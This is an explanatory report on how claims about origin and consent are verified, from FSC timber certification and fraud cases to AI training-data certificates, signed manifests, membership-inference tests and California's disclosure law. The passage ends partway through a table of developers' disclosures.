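The FSC system has two main kinds of certificate. A forest management certificate covers a forest. Auditors visit the logging sites, read the management plan, talk to workers and neighbours, and compare what they find with a standard on legality, labour, Indigenous peoples' rights and wildlife. A chain-of-custody certificate covers a company that processes or trades the wood. Auditors mostly examine the company's records of purchases, stock and sales. A table can carry the logo only if every company that owned the wood, from the forest to the factory, held a certificate.

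The FSC writes the standards, and certification bodies do the audits. Assurance Services International (ASI), a company the FSC set up, accredits and supervises these bodies. The forest owner or factory chooses a certification body and pays it. A strict auditor therefore risks losing clients to a more lenient one, and ASI has to counteract this with its own inspections.

This arrangement also makes it hard to hold anyone responsible. Earthsight, a British investigative group, asked the FSC why the logging company Samise had kept its certificate after a federal authority suspended its logging rights. In replies published by Earthsight, the FSC said certification bodies decide whether to suspend certificates, and referred the question to Imaflora, the body Samise had hired.

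### How uncertified wood can carry the label

A paper mill cannot easily keep certified and uncertified wood apart, so the FSC lets companies mix them. The uncertified part must be recycled or "controlled", which means that somebody has checked that it is unlikely to come from illegal logging or a few other unacceptable sources. FSC's *Chain of Custody Certification* (2021) sets out three ways to decide what a company may claim about the result:

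- **Transfer system:** the product takes the claim of the wood that went into it. If the company mixes wood with different claims, the whole batch takes the lowest.
- **Percentage system:** all the products carry the certified share of the wood used over a set period. The share normally has to reach 70% before they can bear the "FSC Mix" label.
- **Credit system:** the company earns credits for the certified wood it buys and can label a matching quantity of products.

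For example, a sawmill buys 600 cubic metres of certified logs and 400 of controlled logs. Half of the wood becomes sawdust and offcuts, leaving 500 cubic metres of boards.

| System | What the mill can sell | What it can label |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer, logs mixed | 500 m³ as controlled wood | Nothing |
| Transfer, logs kept apart | 300 m³ as fully certified, 200 m³ as controlled wood | 300 m³ |
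| Percentage | 500 m³ as 60% certified | Nothing, since 60% is too low |
| Credit | 300 m³ as "FSC Mix Credit", 200 m³ as controlled wood | 300 m³ |

Under the credit system, the labelled and unlabelled boards can come from the same pile. The mill chooses which ones to label, and a labelled board may contain no certified wood. This is a reasonable way to pay for good forestry, because the customer's money still supports 600 cubic metres of certified logging. Credits would not work for consent, because a vendor with permission for 600 hours of speech and none for another 400 could label any 600 hours as consented, including recordings of people who had refused.

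The three systems are likely to stay, since FSC's *Chain of Custody Certification* (2026), a draft of the next version, keeps all of them. FSC's *CoC Standard* gives July 2027 as the target date for the revised rules to take effect.

### How volume fraud passes an audit

A trader can easily sell more wood as certified than certified forests supplied. For example, it buys 100 cubic metres of certified plywood and sells it to a German furniture maker. It then buys 200 cubic metres of uncertified plywood, sells that to a Polish flooring company with an FSC claim on the invoice, and leaves the invoice out of the books it shows its auditor.

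The trader's auditor sees records of 100 cubic metres bought and 100 sold. The flooring company's auditor sees an invoice from a supplier with a valid certificate. Both companies pass, although the trader has sold 300 cubic metres as certified and bought only 100. Either auditor could discover the fraud by comparing the flooring company's purchases with the trader's recorded sales, but each normally sees only one company's books.

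The FSC could not routinely compare them either, because companies do not have to report their sales to it. Mongabay's *FSC to vote on new traceability rules amid fraud allegations* (2025) quotes Phil Guillery, the FSC's integrity director from 2011 to 2021, who believed that "20-30% of claims in the system were false" in his time. Guillery said in an article by Preferred by Nature, a non-profit that has itself certified forests, that companies passed off uncertified wood because they knew auditors were unlikely to notice. Lesprom's *FSC defends integrity amid criticism, cites blockchain tracing and 2024 Eurasia probe* reports the FSC's reply that such figures were outdated and lacked verified evidence. A senior FSC official told Mongabay anonymously that the true figure was probably higher.

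None of these people had measured the fraud. Guillery knew the system well, but an integrity director mostly sees suspicious supply chains, so his estimate may be too high for ordinary ones. Earthsight's estimate of $10 billion to $30 billion a year is even less certain, and Mongabay could not verify it. Earthsight also noted that the certified forest area had fallen by 30% since 2022, when the FSC excluded Russia and Belarus, while the number of companies licensed to handle certified wood had grown by 37%. The FSC attributed the growth to demand. That could be true if each company now handles less wood, but the FSC would need the missing sales records to show this.

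### Matching sales to purchases

When the FSC suspects a product, it can order transaction verification. ASI collects a year's records from every certificate holder that trades in the product and checks whether each purchase matches the seller's record of the sale. In the example above, it would find 200 cubic metres in the flooring company's purchases that the trader had not declared as sales.

The FSC has done this for products including charcoal, bamboo, wood pellets and several kinds of plywood. Peter Feilberg, the head of Preferred by Nature, told Mongabay that the work can take one or two years because investigators have to chase paper records, and by then people have bought the products. He said the work covers a "very, very tiny share" of FSC wood. Earthsight counted ten frauds that the FSC had confirmed since 2017 and found that outsiders had apparently prompted the investigation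 in all but one, although the FSC calls its oversight proactive.

Penalties can also end early. In October 2022 the FSC blocked An Viet Phat, a large Vietnamese pellet maker, for making false claims about large volumes of pellets. The block was supposed to last three and a half years, but the company returned after 14 months, according to Earthsight's *Fraud at FSC Briefing* (2025).

A continuous check now exists, but companies do not have to use it. The FSC opened FSC Trace, an online record of sales, to all certificate holders around the beginning of 2026, in what FSC called a "soft release". It works as follows:

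1. The buyer or seller enters a sale, with the date, product, species and quantity.
2. The other company sees everything except the quantity, which it must enter itself.
3. If the details match and the quantities are within 5% of each other, the system records the sale permanently. Either company can add a correction later, but the other has to agree to it.

Hiding the quantity is a good idea because the second company cannot copy the first one's figure. But users can choose which products to enter, so the dishonest trader could enter its sale to the furniture maker and leave out the sale to the flooring company. The 5% allowance could also add up. If every buyer overstated its purchase by 5% and the system accepted that as its stock, five sales in a row would turn 100 cubic metres into almost 128.

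According to FSC, the forest manager can also enter where and when the trees were cut, but the system does not automatically check the location. A matched sale shows only that two companies agree about it, so the wood can still come from anywhere if both are lying.

In October 2025 FSC members passed Motion 30, proposed by the British retailer Kingfisher. It asks the FSC to plan a system in which every certified company reports every sale. The plan has a target date of 2030. Members still have to decide whether to make the system compulsory, and Mongabay expected that vote in 2028. The FSC has separately committed to requiring FSC Trace in some high-risk supply chains.

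Any compulsory system needs a majority in each of three chambers, which represent environmental, social and economic interests. The economic chamber consists of companies and has rejected similar measures before. Members who would have to do the extra paperwork can therefore block such a system, although honest companies among them would benefit if cheats could no longer undercut them.

### Certified beech from Ukraine

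Even perfect matching would not help if the forest certificate were wrong. In June 2020, Earthsight's *Flatpacked Forests* traced wood from the Ukrainian Carpathians to Ikea's shops, using official files, satellite images and whistleblowers. The wood came from the place listed in its papers, and the forests were certified, but Earthsight concluded that some of the logging had been illegal.

One supplier was a state forestry enterprise in Velykyy Bychkiv. Ukraine restricts logging in spring so that animals can breed undisturbed. In 2018, state inspectors found that the enterprise was illegally granting permits during this period. The practice continued for the next two years, according to Mongabay's *Ikea using illegally sourced wood from Ukraine, campaigners say* (2020). A campaigner said the enterprise risked a fine of only $20, which the inspectors had not imposed. After Earthsight's report,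 the Ukrainian authorities opened criminal proceedings, and Ikea said it would ask the FSC to audit its supply chain.

The FSC replied that it was "fully aware of the difficult environment in Ukraine", including corruption and weak law enforcement, in a statement that Earthsight reprinted and answered in its *Flatpacked Forests FAQ* (2020). Those conditions explain why the violations happened but make it harder to explain why auditors missed them. The FSC knew the risk was high, and state inspectors had already recorded the problem. An auditor could have found it by checking the dates on the logging permits.

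There were earlier reasons to distrust official documents. Euromaidan Press' *IKEA’s most iconic chairs produced from illegal clearcuts in Ukraine* recounts Earthsight's findings that under President Viktor Yanukovych, who fled in 2014, foreign importers bribed the head of the state forestry agency for timber, much of it FSC-certified. An auditor who relied on the agency's documents would have been trusting an agency whose head took bribes.

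### Russian birch under other names

The birch plywood trade is a case of false origin. The EU's ban on Russian and Belarusian wood products took effect in July 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. Kazakhstan has few forests and had never exported birch plywood to the EU before that month, but by October about 230 large truckloads a month were arriving at the EU's border. The warning was visible in ordinary trade statistics, as it was with Rwanda's tantalum.

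For its January 2025 report *Blood-stained birch*, Earthsight had researchers pose as buyers for nine months. Sales staff at Russian factories explained how they sent plywood through Turkey, Kazakhstan or China, where partners repackaged it and changed the documents. A saleswoman for Tianma Lvjian, a Chinese manufacturer, offered Russian plywood with certificates of Chinese origin. Tianma denied the allegations and said its Russian plywood was for sale only outside the EU.

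Tianma's largest EU customer in the shipping records was Forest Trafic, a Spanish wholesaler. When Earthsight asked about the purchases, Forest Trafic produced Tianma's FSC chain-of-custody certificate and another certificate from the inspection company Bureau Veritas, but admitted that neither ruled out fraud by the supplier. Earthsight had no evidence that Forest Trafic knew of any fraud, and the wholesaler had probably done more than many importers. However, a certificate that covers a company's procedures cannot establish the origin of 56 containers.

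The FSC's own investigators examined the 2023 trades of 665 certificate holders that dealt in birch panels and found no evidence that any had bought wood from Russian companies, according to FSC's *Results of the Eurasia birch wood panel investigation*. The FSC did block eight companies after a related inquiry into birch plywood. FSC's *Final results of the birch plywood supply chain investigation* reports that investigators had trouble confirming where the birch grew, because some companies had given up their certificates before the inquiry ended, some did not cooperate and others lacked documents. The finding of no evidence is therefore weak reassurance, since a company that had bought Russian birch would have had good reason to give up its certificate. The finding also covers only purchases from Russian companies, whereas the launderers' customers bought from Chinese, Turkish or Kazakh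 ones.

### Testing where the wood grew

A laboratory can test a claimed origin without relying on anyone's papers. Rainwater in different places contains different proportions of the heavier forms, or isotopes, of hydrogen and oxygen, and soils differ in their nitrogen, sulphur and trace metals. Trees absorb these as they grow. The laboratory measures the proportions in a piece of wood and compares them with samples from trees in known places. If the wood differs too much from the trees in the place on the label, the claim fails.

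The test can reject a true claim or accept a false one, and reducing one kind of error increases the other. *A framework for tracing timber following the Ukraine invasion* (Mortier, Truszkowski and colleagues, 2024) presents a version for wood from eastern Europe. Tuned to reject few true claims, it caught only 40% to 60% of simulated false ones, depending on how large an area the claim covered. When used to estimate where the wood came from, it was typically off by 180 to 230 kilometres. That is accurate enough to distinguish western Siberian wood from Spanish wood, but not wood from opposite sides of the Latvian border.

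They needed 900 reference samples to do this. Other regions and kinds of tree need their own samples, and foreign collectors can no longer easily get new ones in Russia. The method also works better in some places than others. In *Developing forensic tools for an African timber*, Vlam, de Groot and colleagues (2018) could trace a Central African hardwood to its region with genetic markers but not with isotopes.

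In April 2025 World Forest ID, a non-profit that collects reference samples, reported that 46% of 52 certified samples had incorrect origin claims. Some of the samples carried a rival label, PEFC, so Earthsight calculated that between 36% and 55% of the FSC samples had failed. These limits are approximate because the published shares for the two labels add up to 102%. Laboratory error is unlikely to explain the result. If the test wrongly rejected one correctly labelled sample in twenty, only two or three of the 52 would have failed by mistake, but about 24 failed. The samples were birch, which smugglers had a particular reason to relabel, so the percentage can't be assumed to hold for all FSC products.

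An isotope test shows where a tree grew, so it cannot catch a trader who sells uncertified plywood as certified if both kinds come from the same species and country. Likewise, a test of where someone made a voice recording, or of whether a model trained on it, cannot show whether the speaker consented.

### What happened when auditors no longer depended on their clients

Economists have tested whether auditors become more honest when the company they inspect stops choosing and paying them. The Indian state of Gujarat required heavily polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year trial at 473 factories. They chose about half at random and changed the rules for them:

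- The trial assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Engineers went back to some factories unannounced and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The other factories went on hiring their own auditors. Independent engineers also measured pollution at these factories to check the auditors' reports. The auditors had reported that 7% of the factories exceeded the limit for particulates, while the engineers found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, which suggests that the auditors made them up.

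Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. Auditors who worked in both groups were more honest at the factories where the new rules applied, so it is unlikely that the trial had simply recruited better people. Those factories also polluted less, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. Honest reports mattered because the regulator could impose heavy penalties on the worst polluters.

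The trial introduced random assignment, the pay changes and the repeat visits together, so it cannot show how much each contributed to the improvement. Random assignment without repeat visits might have achieved less, since a lazy auditor could still invent readings for a company that was not a client.

The FSC could adopt all of these changes. Certificate holders could pay into a common fund, and ASI could assign auditors and send others to repeat some of the visits. The main obstacle is that certification is voluntary, so a sawmill that dislikes a strict auditor can give up its certificate, whereas a Gujarati factory could not opt out of its audit. Sawmills would have less reason to leave if large buyers such as Ikea insisted on the label.

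Data buyers could copy the model on a small scale. Several developers could pay into a fund that assigns auditors to their vendors at random and pays other auditors to call some of the same speakers again. In the Spirit Airlines sale, by contrast, the buyer paid the company that certified the records.

### Whether certified forests are in better condition

Zwerts, Sterck and colleagues (2024), in *FSC-certified forest management benefits large mammals compared to non-FSC*, analysed 1.3 million camera-trap photographs from 14 logging concessions in Gabon and the Republic of Congo. Large mammals, including forest elephants and gorillas, were more common in certified concessions than in similar uncertified ones. This makes sense, because certified companies there have to control hunting and close old logging roads that hunters would otherwise use. However, the cameras did not record what the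 forests were like before certification, and companies whose forests already had more wildlife may have been more willing to apply.

Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak dealt with that problem in *Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia* (2015) by comparing villages near certified logging with similar villages near uncertified logging between 2000 and 2008. They estimated that certification reduced deforestation by five percentage points. Families near certified logging also relied less on firewood and had fewer respiratory infections. But certified areas had more small clearings inside the forest.

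Other researchers have found no benefit. In *Does eco-certification stem tropical deforestation?* (2018), Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter compared certified forests in Mexico with similar uncertified ones over time and detected no effect on deforestation. Villalobos, Coria and Nordén reached a similar conclusion about small private owners in *Has Forest Certification Reduced Forest Degradation in Sweden?* (2018). The Finnish conservation group Suomen luonnonsuojeluliitto reports in *Metsäyhtiöt kiinni FSC-rikkeistä* (December 2026) that it still finds companies breaking the rules.

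How much owners had to change to get the certificate may explain the difference. A Swedish owner who already follows strict national laws may need only some extra paperwork, while a logging company in Gabon may have to hire guards and block roads. A certificate for training data would probably have the same weakness if the first vendors to apply were those that already kept good consent records.

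## Certificates, signed records and model tests for training data

Fairly Trained, a non-profit, certifies generative AI models based on their training data. Ed Newton-Rex, a computer scientist, launched it in January 2024 after resigning from Stability AI over its use of copyrighted work without permission. Others have developed signed records, which reveal whether someone has swapped or altered a file, and tests for traces of a particular text in a finished model.

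### What Fairly Trained certifies

To qualify, a developer must show that all its training data falls into one of four categories, set out in Fairly Trained's *Licensed Model Certification*:

- a party with the necessary rights supplied it for training under a contract;
- it has an open licence that suits the use;
- it is in the public domain worldwide;
- the developer owns it outright.

The developer must also have a robust process for checking its suppliers' rights and keep records of the training data used for each model. Models that rely on fair use do not qualify, so Anthropic could not have certified a model trained on the print books it bought and scanned, although Judge Alsup found that use lawful. The certificate is therefore mainly about whether the developer had permission to use the data.

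Fairly Trained bases its decision on a written submission. In Scientific American's *This Computer Scientist Seeks a Future Where AI Development Values Copyright*, an interview from the scheme's first months, Newton-Rex said that much of the process was "trust-based" and that "we don't come in and dive into your systems". He thought this was adequate for now because companies that train without permission are usually open about it. That described the large developers who argue fair use in court reasonably well, but it is less reassuring about a small company that wants certification and has one dataset of doubtful origin.

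The applicant pays, as in forest certification. Applying costs $150 to $500, depending on revenue, and successful applicants then pay $500 to $6,000 a year. Fairly Trained therefore earns most of its money from the applicants it approves. The fees are too small to give it much incentive to approve weak applications, but they wouldn't cover a serious audit either. Fairly Trained reviews each certificate annually and, according to its *FAQs*, expects certified companies to report changes in their own practices.

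By August 2024 Fairly Trained had announced 16 certifications. The first nine went to companies, most of them in music. *Announcing our newly certified models (including LLM & speech) and new supporters* added five, including the first for a language model, KL3M, whose makers also built the KL3M data project. The last two covered only parts of a product. *Updating our individual model certification* explains that an image generator may combine three models that were trained on different data, and that other companies may have made some of those models. A company with a certificate for only some of its models must now tell users which ones are certified.

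Fairly Trained's certification does little to help a developer choose between data vendors, because it covers models, not datasets. It is more useful to the developer's customers, who learn that someone has read an account of the licences and found it satisfactory, which is some evidence that the permission covers AI training. The certification does not show who made the data or whether those people agreed, because Fairly Trained counts a licence from a record label or stock-image library as consent. Fairly Trained acknowledges that creators disagree about this and says it does not mean to end the debate.

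### The Data & Trust Alliance's provenance standards

Certifiers and buyers who do their own checks need records. The Data & Trust Alliance, a non-profit consortium of large companies, has written a common format for them. *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI*, by Lisa Bobbit, lists eight areas that a dataset's record should cover. Bobbit is an engineer at Cisco and co-chairs the committee now developing the format at OASIS, which publishes technical standards. The table applies the eight areas to an AI-generated picture uploaded to a stock library.

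| Area | What the record covers | A possible entry for the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Where the data originated | A named contributor |
| Lineage | What has happened to it since | Uploaded, labelled as AI-made, chosen for training |
| Legal rights | Who may use it, and in what circumstances | The contributor's licence to the library |
| Privacy and protection | How much security it needs | Little, unless it shows a real person |
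| Recency | When somebody generated it | The date of creation |
| Data type | What it is and how somebody generated it | An image made with a named generator |
| Intended use | What it is meant for | Sale as a stock picture; AI training |
| Restrictions | What users may not do with it | Any limits in the generator's terms |

*Frequently Asked Questions*, on a demonstration site for the standards, states that version 1.0.0 has 22 separate fields. The most useful one for a buyer of voice recordings may be a refinement, reported by the software news site CMS Critic, that covers the consent wording people saw when a company collected their data. With that wording, a developer can judge whether the consent extends to training and resale instead of relying on the vendor's summary.

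IBM helped write the Data Provenance Standards and tested them on several kinds of dataset. IBM's *Optimizing data governance with the Data & Trust Alliance Data Provenance Standards* (2024) reports that IBM staff cleared data for use faster, but it gives no figures and attributes part of the gain to other improvements made at the same time. The test also showed a problem with a draft question that asked whether data was anonymised, which nobody can answer accurately without knowing several legal definitions. IBM suggested asking which privacy tool the supplier had used instead. This is good advice for any supplier questionnaire, because a buyer can check the name of a tool more easily than a legal conclusion.

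IBM's specialists reviewed the completed records with the colleagues who had filled them in. A developer buying data from a stranger cannot do this as easily, and IBM notes that public provenance information is sometimes wrong or missing. OASIS has not yet finished its version. It published a draft dated 7 May 2026 and invited comments until 12 June (*Invitation to comment on DPS TC's Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01*, 2026).

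### Adobe Firefly and the pictures made by other AI systems

Adobe released its image generator, Firefly, in 2023 as a "commercially safe" alternative to competitors such as Midjourney, which were trained on images scraped from the internet. Adobe said it had trained Firefly mainly on Adobe Stock, its library of hundreds of millions of licensed images. In April 2024, Bloomberg's *Adobe’s ‘Ethical’ AI Firefly Used Rivals’ AI Images for Training* (2024) revealed that some of those images came from Midjourney and other AI generators. Contributors had generated the images, uploaded them to Adobe Stock and licensed them like any other picture.

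In *Adobe's Firefly Image Generator Was Partially Trained on AI Images From Midjourney*, Shibu reports Adobe's reply that AI-made images were only about 5% of the training data. Adobe included them deliberately. The technology site iMore quotes an Adobe employee who wrote that "we decided to include this content for the commercially released version". Adobe also paid the images' contributors a bonus for helping to train Firefly.

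The Decoder, an AI news site, concluded that Adobe's description of its training data was technically correct but not fully transparent. Adobe had a licence from each contributor, but the contributors could not give permission on behalf of the artists whose pictures had trained Midjourney. Adobe may not have needed that permission, because a generated picture is usually not a copy of a particular artist's work. Rebecca Tushnet, a Harvard law professor quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Adobe’s ‘Ethical’ Firefly AI Was Trained on Midjourney Images* (2024), thought the images probably did not make Firefly less commercially safe, but that they undermined the idea that it was different from its competitors.

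Fairly Trained requires any model that generates synthetic training data to meet the four-category test itself, so Midjourney's pictures should have disqualified Firefly had Adobe applied. But a reviewer would have learned about the pictures only if Adobe had mentioned them. Adobe could not have given a full answer from its own forms, because contributors had to label a picture as AI-made but did not have to name the generator, according to MarketBeat (2024).

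A Data & Trust Alliance record would have helped more, since it has a field for how the data was created. But the standards describe whole datasets, so "licensed images, some AI-generated" would be a true entry for millions of pictures. For the record to be useful, a buyer would need the name of the generator behind each AI-generated picture, and Adobe would have had to ask for it at upload.

### Hashes, signatures and manifests

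Even an accurate record is of little use if somebody later changes it or attaches it to different files. Cryptography can prevent both. The basic tool is a hash, a short code that a program computes from a file's contents. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns the word "hello" into a 64-character code beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one beginning 185f8db3. Anyone who repeats the calculation gets the same code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same code.

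A digital signature connects a document to its signer. The contractor that recorded the phone conversations, for example, would keep a secret key and publish a matching public key. It would use the secret key to compute a signature from the document, and anyone could then use the public key to confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that text.

The contractor can then prepare a manifest that lists the files, with the hash of each and some facts about it, and sign the whole manifest. A very short manifest might list three calls.

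| File | Hash begins | Speaker | Stated permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| call-001 | 9f3a07 | S-417 | AI training and resale |
| call-002 | 41be6c | S-418 | AI training and resale |
| call-003 | d20895 | S-419 | AI training by the contractor only |

A developer that gets the calls through a vendor verifies the signature, computes each file's hash and compares it with the list. The hash will not match if the vendor has replaced call-002 with part of a podcast, and any fourth file the vendor has added will have no entry in the list. The developer should also reject call-003, because the speaker did not agree to resale.

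The contractor can combine the hashes of 8,000 recordings in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on until a single code represents the entire collection. The vendor can later prove that one recording belongs to the collection by supplying that recording and 13 intermediate hashes, without showing the other 7,999 recordings. Publishing the final code on a fixed date also prevents anyone from adding recordings later without being detected.

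Even a small edit, such as trimming ten seconds of silence from a recording, changes the file's hash. The vendor then has to sign another record linking the old file to the new one, and the developer can check that link only if it also has the original. It may be simpler for the developer to buy the original audio and trim it in-house.

### How a valid signature can cover a false statement

A dishonest contractor could download a podcast, save it as call-004, invent a speaker S-420, enter "AI training and resale" as the permission and sign the manifest. The signature would be valid and the hash would match, because the calculation treats the permission statement as a string of characters and does not test whether it is true. Similarly, a genuine mine tag can be attached to a bag of ore from somewhere else.

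The contractor may also be honestly mistaken, because its recruiters may have misled the speakers, as workers collecting face scans for Google allegedly misled volunteers.

Better records can make some lies about consent harder. The contractor could add a hash of the consent screen to each entry, so that nobody can later claim that the speaker saw wording that gave broader permission. The speaker's phone could also sign the entry, although a contractor that controls the app could sign entries for phones that don't exist. Each speaker could also read the consent statement aloud, so that the voice can be compared with the one in the call. Microsoft asks for such a statement before a customer can build a custom synthetic voice with its service. The comparison ties the permission to the recording without relying on the contractor's list, but it can require a voiceprint, which in Illinois needs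 the speaker's written release. Voice cloning has also made spoken statements easier to fake.

Signed records are best at showing whether the delivered files are the ones on the list. They are weaker evidence of who the speakers are and what they agreed to, because they show only what someone stated and who stated it. That has some value in a lawsuit, because the contractor can't deny having made the statement.

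### Proving which data trained a model

A signed manifest covers what the developer received. Its customers may want to know whether the developer trained on those files and nothing else. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a way to find out, which they called proof of training data. It works roughly as follows:

1. Before training, the developer commits to its data and to the random number that will determine the order in which the model sees it. This makes it harder to invent a convenient history afterwards.
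2. During training, the developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals.
3. The developer gives a verifier the data, the code and the saved copies.
4. The verifier repeats a few stretches of the training and checks that each one leads from one saved copy to something very close to the next.
5. The verifier also tests each copy on the data that the model had supposedly just seen. Models do slightly better on recent material for a while, so if this effect is missing, the developer may not have used the data it listed.

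The verifier has to see the model and its data, which many developers would allow only under strict confidentiality. The tests may also miss a small amount of undeclared data. Such a miss matters less to a regulator who wants to know what a model was mostly trained on than to someone like Paul Lehrman, whose recordings would be a tiny part of a large speech dataset.

Zero-knowledge proofs could solve the confidentiality problem because they let one party convince another that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) applies them to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it trains only a small set of added numbers and leaves the original model unchanged. The developer commits to a manifest of sources, licences and processing steps, then proves that each training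 step used data from the manifest and followed the declared procedure. The system combines the proofs for all the steps into one and can also enforce quotas, such as a limit on how much of the training comes from a particular source.

Each training step takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds to prove, so proving 1,000 steps one after another would take about five to nine hours. The final proof is 4 to 6 megabytes, and a customer can check it in under a fifth of a second. The method makes the model slightly worse at predicting text, raising its perplexity by 2–3%. These figures need some caution, partly because the paper is oddly assembled, with long passages on Wi-Fi sensing that have little to do with fine-tuning. If they hold up, the overhead would be acceptable for a bank or hospital adapting a model to its own documents. They do not show that proving the training of a large model from scratch would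 be practical.

Starting from an existing public model leaves a larger gap, because the proof covers only what the developer added. A developer could fine-tune an early version of LLaMA on fully documented conversations and prove every step, even though Meta had trained LLaMA itself on Books3. Akgül and colleagues also accept that verifying training is "hollow without credible claims about the data". Their proof commits the developer to the licence it entered in the manifest but doesn't check whether that licence is correct, so a set of pirated books falsely labelled as MIT-licensed would pass.

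### Looking for traces in a finished model

When there are no reliable records, an outsider can examine the model itself. Membership inference tests whether a particular text or recording was in the training data. A language model assigns a probability to each next word, and these probabilities are usually higher for a passage it was trained on. But they are also high for clichés and widely quoted passages, so the tester needs a comparison. The best methods train similar models with and without the passage and check which group the suspect model resembles.

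Researchers often score these tests by pairing a text from the training data with one from outside it and counting how often the test picks the training text. Guessing would score 50%. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried several tests on models of up to 12 billion parameters trained on The Pile. In most settings, the tests barely did better than guessing. Some tests that seemed to succeed had compared older texts in the training data with newer ones outside it, and probably detected only the difference in age.

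Stronger methods help somewhat. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained many comparison models, which an outsider could rarely afford to do for a commercial system. Their tests still scored below 70% under realistic training conditions. For many individual texts, the verdict was so sensitive to chance variations in training that it was no better than a coin toss. Testing is easier when a model has trained on the same material many times, which is common in fine-tuning but less so in the first, much larger stage of training.

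Even when a test has a low false-alarm rate, most of its alarms can be false. Suppose a test catches 20% of the texts a model was trained on and wrongly flags 1% of the others. A publisher runs it on 10,000 articles, of which the developer used 100. The test correctly flags 20 articles and wrongly flags 99, so about five out of six alarms are false. The publisher also could not be certain that the false-alarm rate was 1%. Zhang, Das and colleagues argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) that nobody can measure this rate properly unless they know how the same model would have behaved without the disputed data.

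### Planted markers

Authors can get around that problem by preparing before they publish. An author generates 1,000 random strings of words, picks one at random, hides it in the published text and keeps the other 999 private. Later, the author measures how well a model predicts each string. The published string would be the best predicted of the 1,000 by luck only one time in a thousand. Mapmakers used to catch copyists in a similar way by drawing streets that did not exist.

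Getting a model to memorize the marker is difficult. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) planted invented sequences in books used to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters. They could not detect medium-length sequences that appeared 100 times. Detection of long sequences that appeared 1,000 times scored 75%, where guessing scores 50%. Larger models memorize more. In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) could reliably detect hashes that happened to occur at least 90 times in the training data of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters.

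A news site could put the same marker on thousands of pages, but a novelist would have to repeat it so often within one book that it would spoil the book. Developers also remove repeated text from their data to save computing time, which may remove the marker.

A data buyer can use markers more easily because it has the files. If podcast companies gave buyers a list of their planted phrases, a developer could search the call transcripts for them before training. It could also compare the audio with known podcasts, much as a phone app recognises a song. Either search might expose the vendor that used podcasts to fill an order, but not one that secretly recorded private calls.

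### A positive result does not show a lack of permission

Even a perfect test for whether a model was trained on a certain recording cannot show whether the recording was stolen, because a model learns from a file in the same way with or without permission. The developer may have licensed the recording, or bought it from someone who had. The speaker may have agreed years ago and forgotten. A text may also have reached the model through a licensed copy on another site, or through a quotation.

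In the Lovo case, the company had acknowledged making the two voice clones from the actors' recordings. A test confirming this would have added nothing to the dispute over what Lovo had told the actors. Model tests are more useful when a developer denies using certain data. For example, an Illinois narrator who suspects Apple of using their recordings might cite a positive result when asking a court for the purchase records.

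### What a buyer still could not verify

Recordings can pass every one of these checks even if the speakers were misled or never shown a consent screen, because nothing in the files, the signatures or the model would reveal it. In a hypothetical case, the contractor signs a manifest on the day of each call and includes consent wording that clearly allows AI training and resale. The developer proves that it fine-tuned its model only on the listed files, a certifier reads and approves the contracts, and a search finds no podcast in the audio. But the recruiter had told the speakers that the calls were for hearing-aid research and had tapped through the consent screen for them, and their friends at the other end of the line had never seen one.

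Somebody would have to ask the speakers what the recruiter told them. The signed manifest at least makes it harder for the contractor to cheat, because the contractor commits to the complete list before the auditor picks names from it and so cannot replace an unhappy speaker with a coached one. If the recruiter had deceived 5% of the speakers, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. The auditor would still need working phone numbers, which only the contractor has, and the speakers would have to remember what they were told.

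## Disclosure laws for AI developers in California and the European Union

Certificates and signed manifests are optional, but a developer that offers its models in California or the European Union must publish a summary of its training data. The public could learn from these summaries who sold the data and on what terms. So far, it has mostly learned only that developers got some of their data from other companies.

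### What California requires

California enacted AB 2013 in September 2024. Since 1 January 2026, it has required generative AI developers to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets on their websites before offering a system to Californians, whether or not they charge for it. The requirement, in *Civil Code section 3111*, covers systems released since 1 January 2022. It can also apply to companies that substantially modify someone else's model, and the law firm Goodwin (2026) advises them to check whether it does.

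The summary must cover twelve topics, as Popular AI explains in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). The ones that bear most on purchased data are:

- the sources or owners of the datasets;
- whether the developer bought or licensed them;
- whether they include material under copyright, trademark or patent;
- whether they include personal information;
- when the data was collected, and whether collection continues.

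Developers have treated a broad category as a sufficient answer to the first item, although it appears to require them to identify vendors. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a committee weakened the bill before it passed, changing "a description" of the datasets to "a high-level summary" after opponents raised concerns about trade secrets and feasibility. The item on purchases requires only a yes or no, so a developer can answer it fully without giving the seller, the price or the licence terms, and no item covers consent.

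### What the companies published

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in a few short paragraphs. Anthropic published a longer statement, which Johnston criticises in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*. Shen and colleagues quote Google's statement.

| Developer | What it states about data from others | What a reader still cannot tell |
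|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It uses "data that we partner with third parties to access" | Who the partners are, and whether OpenAI bought or licensed the data |
| Anthropic | It gets data from third-party providers "through commercial arrangements" | Who the providers are and where they got the data |
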